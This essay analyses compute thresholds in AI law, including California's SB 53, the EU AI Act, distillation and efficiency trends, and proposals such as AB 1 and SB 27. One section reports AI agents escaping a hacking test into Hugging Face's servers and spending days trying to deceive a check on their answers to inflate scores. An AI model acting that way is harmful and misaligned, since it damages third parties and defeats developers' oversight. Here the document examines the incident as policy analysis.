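Legislators knew the measure was imperfect. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote for the governor before SB 53, favoured compute over other measures of a model's cost but considered it best combined with other kinds of evidence. Governor Gavin Newsom had been more sceptical in 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill that also used 10²⁶, and warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the ones it covered. He signed SB 53, which has the same threshold, a year later.

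### One number for two purposes

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years it is

C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁶ / 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in two years. A model trained then to have that ability would be far below the American threshold and just above the European one. After a third year, such a model would need only 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the European presumption would no longer apply either.

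Threefold is close to Epoch AI's central estimate for language models up to 2023, which is that the compute needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months. The margin of error was wide, from five to 14 months. In two years, the 10²⁶ would shrink to about 3 × 10²⁵ at the slow end of that range and about 3.6 × 10²⁴ at the fast end. The estimate is based on average performance at predicting text, so the compute needed for a particular dangerous ability may fall faster or more slowly. It also leaves out improvements in post-training.

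Meanwhile, the largest developers use more and more compute. If pretraining compute keeps growing 4.5-fold a year, the middle of Epoch AI's 2025 estimate, a developer that uses 10²⁶ FLOP today will use about 2 × 10²⁷ in two years.

Because of these two trends, a legislature would have to raise its threshold about twentyfold over those two years to cover only the leading models of the day, but lower it to a ninth of its original level to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability. The first threshold would then be about 180 times the second.

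In the opening findings of SB 53, California's legislators stress the need to track the frontier without burdening smaller companies behind it. They also acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The law's yearly review favours tracking the frontier, because the Department of Technology must recommend changes that keep the definition on models "at the frontier". Taken literally, this means raising the computing threshold as training budgets grow, even while smaller models become more dangerous.

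### Capable models below the line

Several strong models have already come in under the lines. Three of them are the open models that OpenAI compared with gpt-oss on biology tasks. The standard estimate gives these figures for their pretraining, with the largest Llama 3 model for comparison:

| Model | Pretraining compute | Share of the EU line | Share of the American line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 30% | 3% |
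| DeepSeek-V3, the base of R1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 33% | 3% |
| Qwen3, largest version | 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 48% | 5% |
| Llama 3, largest version | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 380% | 38% |

Counting reinforcement learning would not bring R1's training compute near either threshold. Even with Epoch AI's higher estimate for that stage, the total is about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. On SecureBio's biology tests, R1 scored within a few points of the retrained gpt-oss, which was about level with o3, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time. OpenAI had not judged o3 dangerous in biology, so R1 and gpt-oss weren't necessarily dangerous either. But they came close to a leading model with less than half the compute that triggers Europe's presumption, and about a twentieth or less of the American figure. Llama 3 used roughly ten times as much compute as either of them and is less capable than R1 at reasoning tasks.

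Even within one company, a better model can take less compute to train than an older one. GPT-5 took less than GPT-4.5, so a compute threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed GPT-5.

The most direct evidence from 2026 comes from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said in December that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. This doesn't establish that Anthropic's best model was below the threshold, because the company also sells small, cheap models and its largest ones may have been exceptions. It does mean that SB 53's rules on frontier models did not apply to most of the models that one of the world's leading developers released in the law's first year.

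This is hard to reconcile with a figure from David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he put leading frontier models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP. Both statements can be true if the largest models used more than ten times as much compute as the typical Claude. In that case, neither number is a good guide to which models are dangerous. The big American developers seldom publish their totals, so the public usually has to rely on estimates, though an inspector with access to a company's records could verify the count.

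### Gains that hardly change the count

Post-training counts towards the total in both Europe and California, but it raises the total far less than it raises the model's ability. Suppose a company pretrains a model with 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and uses another 5% to teach it to reason. The total is just under SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, so the developer would have no duties under that law for the model. With the tenfold gain that Epoch AI estimated for reasoning models, it could perform on mathematics and programming like a model trained with close to 10²⁷ FLOP.

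Distillation makes a bigger difference, because the student benefits from the teacher's training but the computing used for that training doesn't count towards the student's total. The Commission does count the computing that a developer uses to generate private synthetic data. But for a teacher with 400 billion active parameters, writing a billion tokens of solutions takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of Europe's threshold. DeepSeek fine-tuned an open model with 32 billion parameters on 800,000 examples, most of them solutions from its R1 model, and the student scored 72.6% on the AIME mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained the same base model with reinforcement learning, it scored 47%.

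The version of New York's law that legislators passed in June 2025 also covered models made by distilling a frontier model, if the computing for the new model cost more than $5 million. This addition is sensible, but it works only if the developer admits which frontier model it distilled or someone else can prove it. A company that distills another company's model by collecting its answers through a public interface has good reason not to admit it.

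The thresholds don't count computing that users add after training. Villalobos and Atkinson thought it possible to cut training compute tenfold by using more computing on each task. That saving is enough to take a model from the American threshold down to the European one. The exchange would suit a company that wanted a model mainly for its own research, or a criminal group that needed it for a few targets.

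Scaffolds and teams of agents add nothing to the computing counted toward a threshold. Someone other than the original developer who fine-tunes a model usually adds far too little to become a frontier developer in California or a provider in Europe.

These effects overlap, so they shouldn't all be multiplied together. Better data from stronger models, for example, is one of the ways in which training has become more efficient. Multiplying a factor of nine from two years of efficiency gains by ten each from post-training, distillation and longer computing at use would give 9,000. A model trained with about 10²² FLOP, less than a twentieth of GPT-3's compute, would then match one trained with 10²⁶ today, which isn't credible. But even one factor of ten is enough to cover the gap between the American and European thresholds.

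### California's law and the attack on Hugging Face

The first serious incident after SB 53 took effect was the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI disclosed the attack itself, but the law did not produce a report. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports Politico's finding that the attack fell outside the state's disclosure rules. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials said it did not meet the reporting threshold.

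"Threshold" here could mean three things: that the models had used too little compute, that the attack had done too little harm, or that OpenAI had not yet released them. The wording of the law points to harm. Developers have to report a "critical safety incident", and there are four kinds:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
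- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury
- a frontier model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The attack did not kill or injure anyone, which rules out the first and third. Stolen data and a few dozen compromised servers also fall far short of a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

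The fourth kind requires no harm, and it is the one lawyers could argue about. The agents spent days trying to deceive a check they believed OpenAI would make on their answers. Deception doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring it out, but ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, and OpenAI had not set out to see whether its agents would deceive their developer. One could argue against counting it because OpenAI had left its monitoring software off, so the agents had little monitoring to get around, and they were mainly trying to inflate their scores. The office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a State Assembly member who wants to amend the law, considers it unclear whether the year's incidents had to be reported, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026).

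OpenAI's research model would not have been exempt just because it was unreleased. The state's reporting form must include a question about whether an incident involved internal use, which would make no sense if the law covered only released models. A model still in training is a harder case, because the definition refers to the compute with which a model "was trained". Constantin reports that OpenAI wants the law to cover models in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could breach another company's security and expose its confidential information.

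Compute would have mattered only if the models had used less than 10²⁶ operations, in which case OpenAI would have had no duty to report even a fatal accident. The public accounts of the attack don't establish whether they did. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announces recommendations for wider incident reporting and for independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. This fits the view that the weak points were the definition of an incident and the stage at which the rules begin to apply. A lower compute threshold would not have fixed either of them.

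### How many models would be covered needlessly?

A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. Epoch AI projects that more than 200 models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide to SB 53, warns of such "scope creep" as computing gets cheaper. Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) says more generally that an overly broad definition subjects relatively harmless models to unnecessary rules.

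Those 200 models would not necessarily be harmless. If efficiency keeps improving threefold a year, a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP four years from now will perform like one that would take 8 × 10²⁷ today. It may be ordinary among its competitors and still be more capable than anything on sale in 2026. Someone who fears a particular ability, such as helping a beginner make a virus, has no reason to drop a model from the list because others have overtaken it. The objection to keeping such models on the list is stronger if society's defences improve over the same years, or if testers establish that models of that size are safe.

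Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *RTFB* that Anthropic has proposed a 10²⁵ computing threshold for federal law and that a California bill would adopt the same figure. Sacks argues that this threshold would burden small firms and independent developers with costs that large companies could absorb, giving the large companies an advantage.

At Llama 3's speed and $2 per GPU-hour, a training run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million. Few independent developers spend that much, and those who only fine-tune someone else's model would not reach the threshold under rules like California's. But a start-up with one good model could reach it, and the price will keep falling. How much this matters depends on what the law then requires of the start-up. SB 53 requires little of a frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue. When it releases a model, it has to publish its website, a way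 to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. A company could write that in an afternoon, but mandatory outside audits at the same threshold would be a serious cost for a firm of 20 people.

A revenue test can also miss powerful models. A laboratory with billions from investors but no product yet could train a model far above 10²⁶ operations without having to give the state a safety framework, because its revenue in the previous year was too low.

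### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute as a first filter that picks out a small number of models for closer examination, not as a way to decide how dangerous a model is. Evidence about capabilities then determines what safeguards the developer needs. Many of the failures above are less serious for a first filter. It can cover some harmless models, because the examination will clear them, and it doesn't need to rank the models it covers.

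SB 53 uses compute and revenue roughly as a filter to determine which companies must have a safety framework. The framework must set out the company's own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how it tests for them. The European presumption is also a filter, since a developer can rebut it with evidence about the particular model.

Missing a dangerous model is a worse mistake than flagging a harmless one, however. Flagging a harmless model wastes the effort of examining it. If a first examination cost $100,000, examining 200 models would cost $20 million, about a seventh of the price of one training run at the American threshold. If the filter misses a dangerous model, no second stage corrects the mistake. The case for using compute as a filter is therefore also a case for setting the threshold well below the point at which people expect danger, and for lowering it as efficiency improves.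 A fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations meets neither condition if capable models are already being trained with less compute.

Regulators also need a way to cover a model that a computing threshold misses. The European Commission can designate such a model, but California's regulators cannot. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers SB 53 would cover, and replaced it with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology. The first are due by 1 January 2027, and only the legislature can act on them. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, gives this as a reason not to copy the law at the federal level. California's legislature passes hundreds of substantial bills a year and can amend a definition fairly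 quickly. Congress is much slower, so a threshold in federal law could stay in force long after it had stopped making sense.

Missing a model is especially harmful to a law like SB 53, which is meant to give the state evidence about the risks of AI so that it can legislate better later. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes this as the law's central idea and lists the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape California's approach for years. The law requires no reports on models below the threshold. If the most worrying models are there, the state's records will make the threshold look better than it is, and officials will have to learn of the mistake from voluntary reports, journalists or an accident.

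## What could replace or repair a fixed threshold?

California has to consider this question every year, because Section 22757.14 of its Business and Professions Code requires the Department of Technology to review SB 53's definitions. The department looks for definitions that are simple, knowable in advance and verifiable, and it must follow any federal definition as far as that fits the law's purposes.

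These criteria mostly concern how easy a definition is to use. For example, a rule that covered only companies based in San Francisco would do well on all of them without identifying the dangerous systems. A definition has to do that too, so it matters whether it accounts for fine-tuning, inference compute and scaffolds, and whether it keeps up with the frontier. Its cost to small developers also matters.

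### A lower line for large companies

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP that would apply only to large companies. A developer would have duties if it trained models above the threshold and either earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. The spending test would partly close the gap that SB 53 leaves for well-funded laboratories with little revenue.

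A developer knows its compute and its budget before it starts training, and an inspector can check both against invoices and accounts. David Sacks objects to the number, warning that a bill Anthropic drafted in October, which also uses 10²⁵, "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). Under the June proposal, this could not happen soon, because a start-up would be exempt until it reached one of the two sums. But the revenue figure would rise only with inflation, so the rule would gradually cover more companies if the industry grew faster than prices.

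The exemption also has a drawback, since a company that spent $900 million a year and earned little could train a model far above the compute threshold without any duties. And no training-compute threshold, high or low, accounts for a larger token budget or a better scaffold. Anthropic expects dangerous models may need less compute over time, and suggests that a capability threshold may then make sense.

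### Counting a model's ancestors

Pistillo and Villalobos, who estimated how much compute developers can save by reusing models, would count compute across a model's whole ancestry. In its simplest form, the count would be

total = compute for the model's own training + the totals of all the models it builds on

Suppose a start-up uses 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to distil a teacher model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. By the usual count, the start-up's model is far below both the European and the American thresholds. If the teacher's training compute is included, the total is 2.02 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about twice the American threshold.

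The method accounts for distillation and fine-tuning better than any other compute rule, but it does badly on California's criteria. The start-up might be unable to calculate its total if the teacher's developer kept its compute figure secret. It might also not know all its model's ancestors, since the web pages used in pretraining often contain other models' answers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, raise a harder case. A model above the threshold helps its developer discover a more efficient architecture, and the developer uses it to train a new model below the threshold. If the new model inherits the old one's compute, every other model trained with that architecture might inherit it too. As AI does more of the research, almost every new model could have an ancestor of this kind.

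A strict version would also be hard on small developers. Someone who spent $100 fine-tuning the largest Llama 3 model would be responsible for a model trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. New York's $5 million minimum for distilled models avoided this, but the Center for Data Innovation reports that the state's legislators removed distillation from the law in March 2026 and adopted California's wording. A workable rule would probably count only the weights a developer starts from and the teachers it deliberately uses, and would exempt anyone who spends little. That exemption would miss cheap fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals.

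### A line that moves with the leaders

Article 3(64) of the EU's AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models. The Commission can also amend the Act's thresholds itself through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object.

A relative definition keeps up with the frontier automatically and can take account of post-training, but a developer can't tell before training whether it will apply, because that depends on what competitors release in the meantime. The 10²⁵ presumption is therefore still useful in Europe, because developers can plan around a known number and use the relative definition to argue for an exception.

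Legislators could also set the compute threshold relative to the largest model, for example by covering every model trained with at least a hundredth of its compute. If the largest took 10²⁷ FLOP, the figure Sacks gives for leading models, the threshold would start at 10²⁵. With training compute growing 4.5-fold a year, it would pass 5 × 10²⁵ after about 13 months. If efficiency kept improving threefold a year, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would by then be as good as one trained with more than three times as much compute at the start. The law would therefore exempt new models that were more capable than some it had covered a year earlier. This would suit small developers and a regulator that only wants to watch for new abilities, but not one that wants to keep a known danger under control.

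A delegated act avoids this problem because officials decide each time whether to raise or lower the number. But frequent changes would make planning difficult, so a new number should apply only to training that starts after its publication.

### Capability thresholds

The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have a technical body, the federal government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, define frontier models. The body would base its definition on capabilities relevant to catastrophic risks, consult companies and make regular updates. Such a definition would measure the danger more directly than compute does, and testers could account for fine-tuning, long token budgets and strong scaffolds.

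Nobody can apply a capability threshold before training. If only dangerous models need thorough testing, someone still has to test every model to find out which ones are dangerous, and small developers would have to pay for tests that clear their models. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that experts still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. They argue that much of the value of regulation lies in collecting evidence before the answers are clear, and that a rule can't do this if it takes effect only once a danger is established.

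The institutions, like most of what the system would need to work, do not yet exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines OpenAI's proposal for federal regulation and finds that it specifies how state laws would be overridden in much more detail than the measurement methods, the thresholds or the bodies that would assess models.

Much depends on who does the testing. Anthropic's June proposal warns that companies may look for whichever evaluator will ask the least of them, and suggests licences, ratings and random assignment. But the bill it drafted in October had no standards or licences for evaluators, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted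 that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. (Anthropic has promised to rewrite part of the bill, but the wording it admitted was imprecise concerned state laws.)

Under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, licensed organisations would assess the largest developers. California has already passed two related laws, which its governor describes as a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems and a public register of AI auditors. These laws may help supply testers, but someone still has to decide which tests count. A technical body could reasonably start with hacking, where a program can often check whether an attack worked, and rely on expert judgment in biology until there are better tests.

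### Rules for companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models, with a trigger such as yearly spending on AI research and development. They point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly used too little training compute to fall under California's failed bill SB 1047. A company's research budget includes reinforcement learning, scaffolds and failed experiments, so the trigger doesn't depend on which kind of research brings the next improvement. Some risks also concern the whole company, such as the theft of its training methods or an employee's sabotage of its safety systems. American law often regulates banks and insurers as companies because their products change quickly.

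A threshold based on spending exempts small developers, and it uses a figure that companies can predict and auditors can check. But small developers can also become dangerous, as California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a training run that costs $140 million today will cost about $16 million in two years, even if the price of computing stays the same. Rules for the biggest spenders may still give the state a year or two of warning, because those companies will usually develop a dangerous ability first, but this helps only if the state uses the time to prepare.

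On 7 December 2026, California legislators introduced two bills that use spending as a trigger. AB 1, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would lower SB 53's compute threshold to 10²⁵. Under Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development would face the strictest rules and would have to accept evaluators assigned by the state.

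Senator Josh Becker's SB 27 is much more aggressive, because it aims to slow AI development down. It applies to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past 12 months and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) puts the number of companies it targets at five. From April 2027 the bill would limit them in two ways:

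- They could use only a certain share of their computing power for frontier research and development.
- They would have to wait for a certain time after last changing a frontier model's weights before using that model to automate their research.

The bill leaves both numbers blank for now. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that companies would also have to publish monthly accounts of how they divide their computing between safety research and other work.

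Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support SB 27 and have advised one of its sponsors. But in *Analyzing SB 27*, they worry that the bill still depends on a fixed threshold, because it exempts models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP from its waiting period. They think a new model just under the threshold could already outperform the older, larger models that companies would be allowed to use, so they recommend removing or revising the exemption.

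Whether they are right depends on how fast efficiency improves. A model under the line would need to be ten times as efficient to match a 10²⁶ FLOP model that is six months older. Epoch AI estimates that efficiency triples each year, which would give only about a 1.7-fold improvement in six months. But that estimate covers pretraining up to 2023, and distillation might make up much of the difference. AI systems that do research could further speed up efficiency gains, which the bill is meant to slow down.

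SB 27 also counts only research spending on models above 10²⁵ FLOP, so a company might escape the rules altogether by moving work to smaller models. Each developer may choose how to measure its computing, and independent checks of its reports would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the limits took effect.

### Duties triggered by events

All the rules so far start by defining who is covered. A law can also attach duties to events, such as a dangerous incident or a significant change to a model. Under Anthropic's June proposal, a covered developer would have to publish a new safety assessment when it released a model that was materially more capable in a dangerous area, or one with materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar ability. The second condition would apply even if the weights stayed the same.

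OpenAI's request to California would add a duty to monitor models still in training or evaluation. The state went further in November 2026, in a report that its Government Operations Agency wrote with advice from four outside experts. According to the governor's office, the report recommends that:

- the state set minimum standards for all AI companies
- independent testers check models throughout training, development and deployment
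- companies report more kinds of incident and have verified plans for shutting their models down
- the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency
- the state be able to cap the development and use of AI that designs its own successors

AB 1 would put some of this into law. Developers would have to assess a frontier model's risks before using it internally as well as before releasing it. They would have 24 hours to report a critical incident, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The bill would also widen the definition of an incident to include last summer's losses of control. Anthropic's proposal would widen it less. It would cover the theft of a model's weights even if nobody was hurt, but a loss of control would still count only if it caused death or injury.

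Reports come after the event. OpenAI acknowledged the attack on Hugging Face two days after tracing it to its own agents, so a 24-hour deadline would have informed the state only about a day earlier. Monitoring might have given a warning before the break-in, so OpenAI's request for mandatory monitoring is at least as important as faster reporting.

Rules triggered by events can capture the effects of fine-tuning, scaffolds and large numbers of agents, because they depend on results. Developers can know in advance which events they must report, though not whether any will occur. Verification is harder because outsiders may notice an attack on another company but won't see a near miss inside a laboratory, and a developer has to judge for itself whether a new version is "materially" more capable. Reporting costs a small developer almost nothing if nothing goes wrong, but continuous monitoring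 and independent testing would be expensive.

Courts can also act without a compute threshold. White reports that California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, alleging that it failed to secure and monitor its models during the tests that led to the attack. A lawsuit may make companies more careful, but it usually comes after the harm.

### One model under each rule

A hypothetical start-up earns $200 million a year and spends $300 million on frontier AI research and development. It trains an efficient model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for about $70 million, without distilling anyone else's model. Tests before release find no dangerous ability. Six months later, the company fine-tunes the model for hacking, using another 5 × 10²³ FLOP, and puts it in a stronger scaffold. The new version can break into well-defended networks. In the last column, the developer instead spends $2 billion a year and already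 has other models above 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Rule | Before training | After the fine-tuning and new scaffold | With a larger developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 as it stands | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Anthropic's line for large companies | Not covered | Not covered | Covered before training |
| Ancestry count, with a line at 10²⁶ | Not covered | Not covered, at 5.05 × 10²⁵ | Not covered |
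| EU definition with the 10²⁵ presumption | Covered | Still covered, unless the company has won an exception | Covered before training |
| Capability threshold | Nobody can tell | Covered once someone tests the new version | Same as for the start-up |
| SB 27 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered before training |
| AB 1 | Covered by the strictest rules | Still covered | Covered before training |
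| Duties triggered by events, for all developers | Monitoring during training | New assessment if the change is material, and a report if an incident follows | Same as for the start-up |

The last row assumes a law with no size limit. If California adopted only OpenAI's request and kept the 10²⁶ threshold, the law would still not cover the start-up's model.

Four of the rules miss the start-up at both stages. Its model is below SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. It also stays below that threshold under the ancestry count, which adds only 1% for the fine-tuning and nothing for the scaffold. Anthropic's rule and SB 27 exempt the company because of its size. The EU covers the model early because its compute threshold is low. But if the start-up had won an exception by showing that its model was well behind the leaders, the new version might go unnoticed until the Commission looked again. A capability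 threshold could also miss the new version if the law requires only one test.

AB 1 does best in this example because it combines a low compute threshold with a spending test and duties triggered by events. It also puts the heaviest burden on the start-up, which would have state evaluators on its premises while its model was still harmless. Federal law could override it, too. Newsweek notes that the draft Great American AI Act could conflict with some of California's proposed testing requirements.

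The outcome changes if the start-up publishes the original weights and a criminal group does the fine-tuning and builds the scaffold. The group won't notify anyone, and the start-up can't see what the group is doing. Under every rule in the table, regulators would then learn of the new version only from an attack. The last chance to prevent that attack is the assessment before release, which has to include the kinds of fine-tuning and scaffold that other people could add later.
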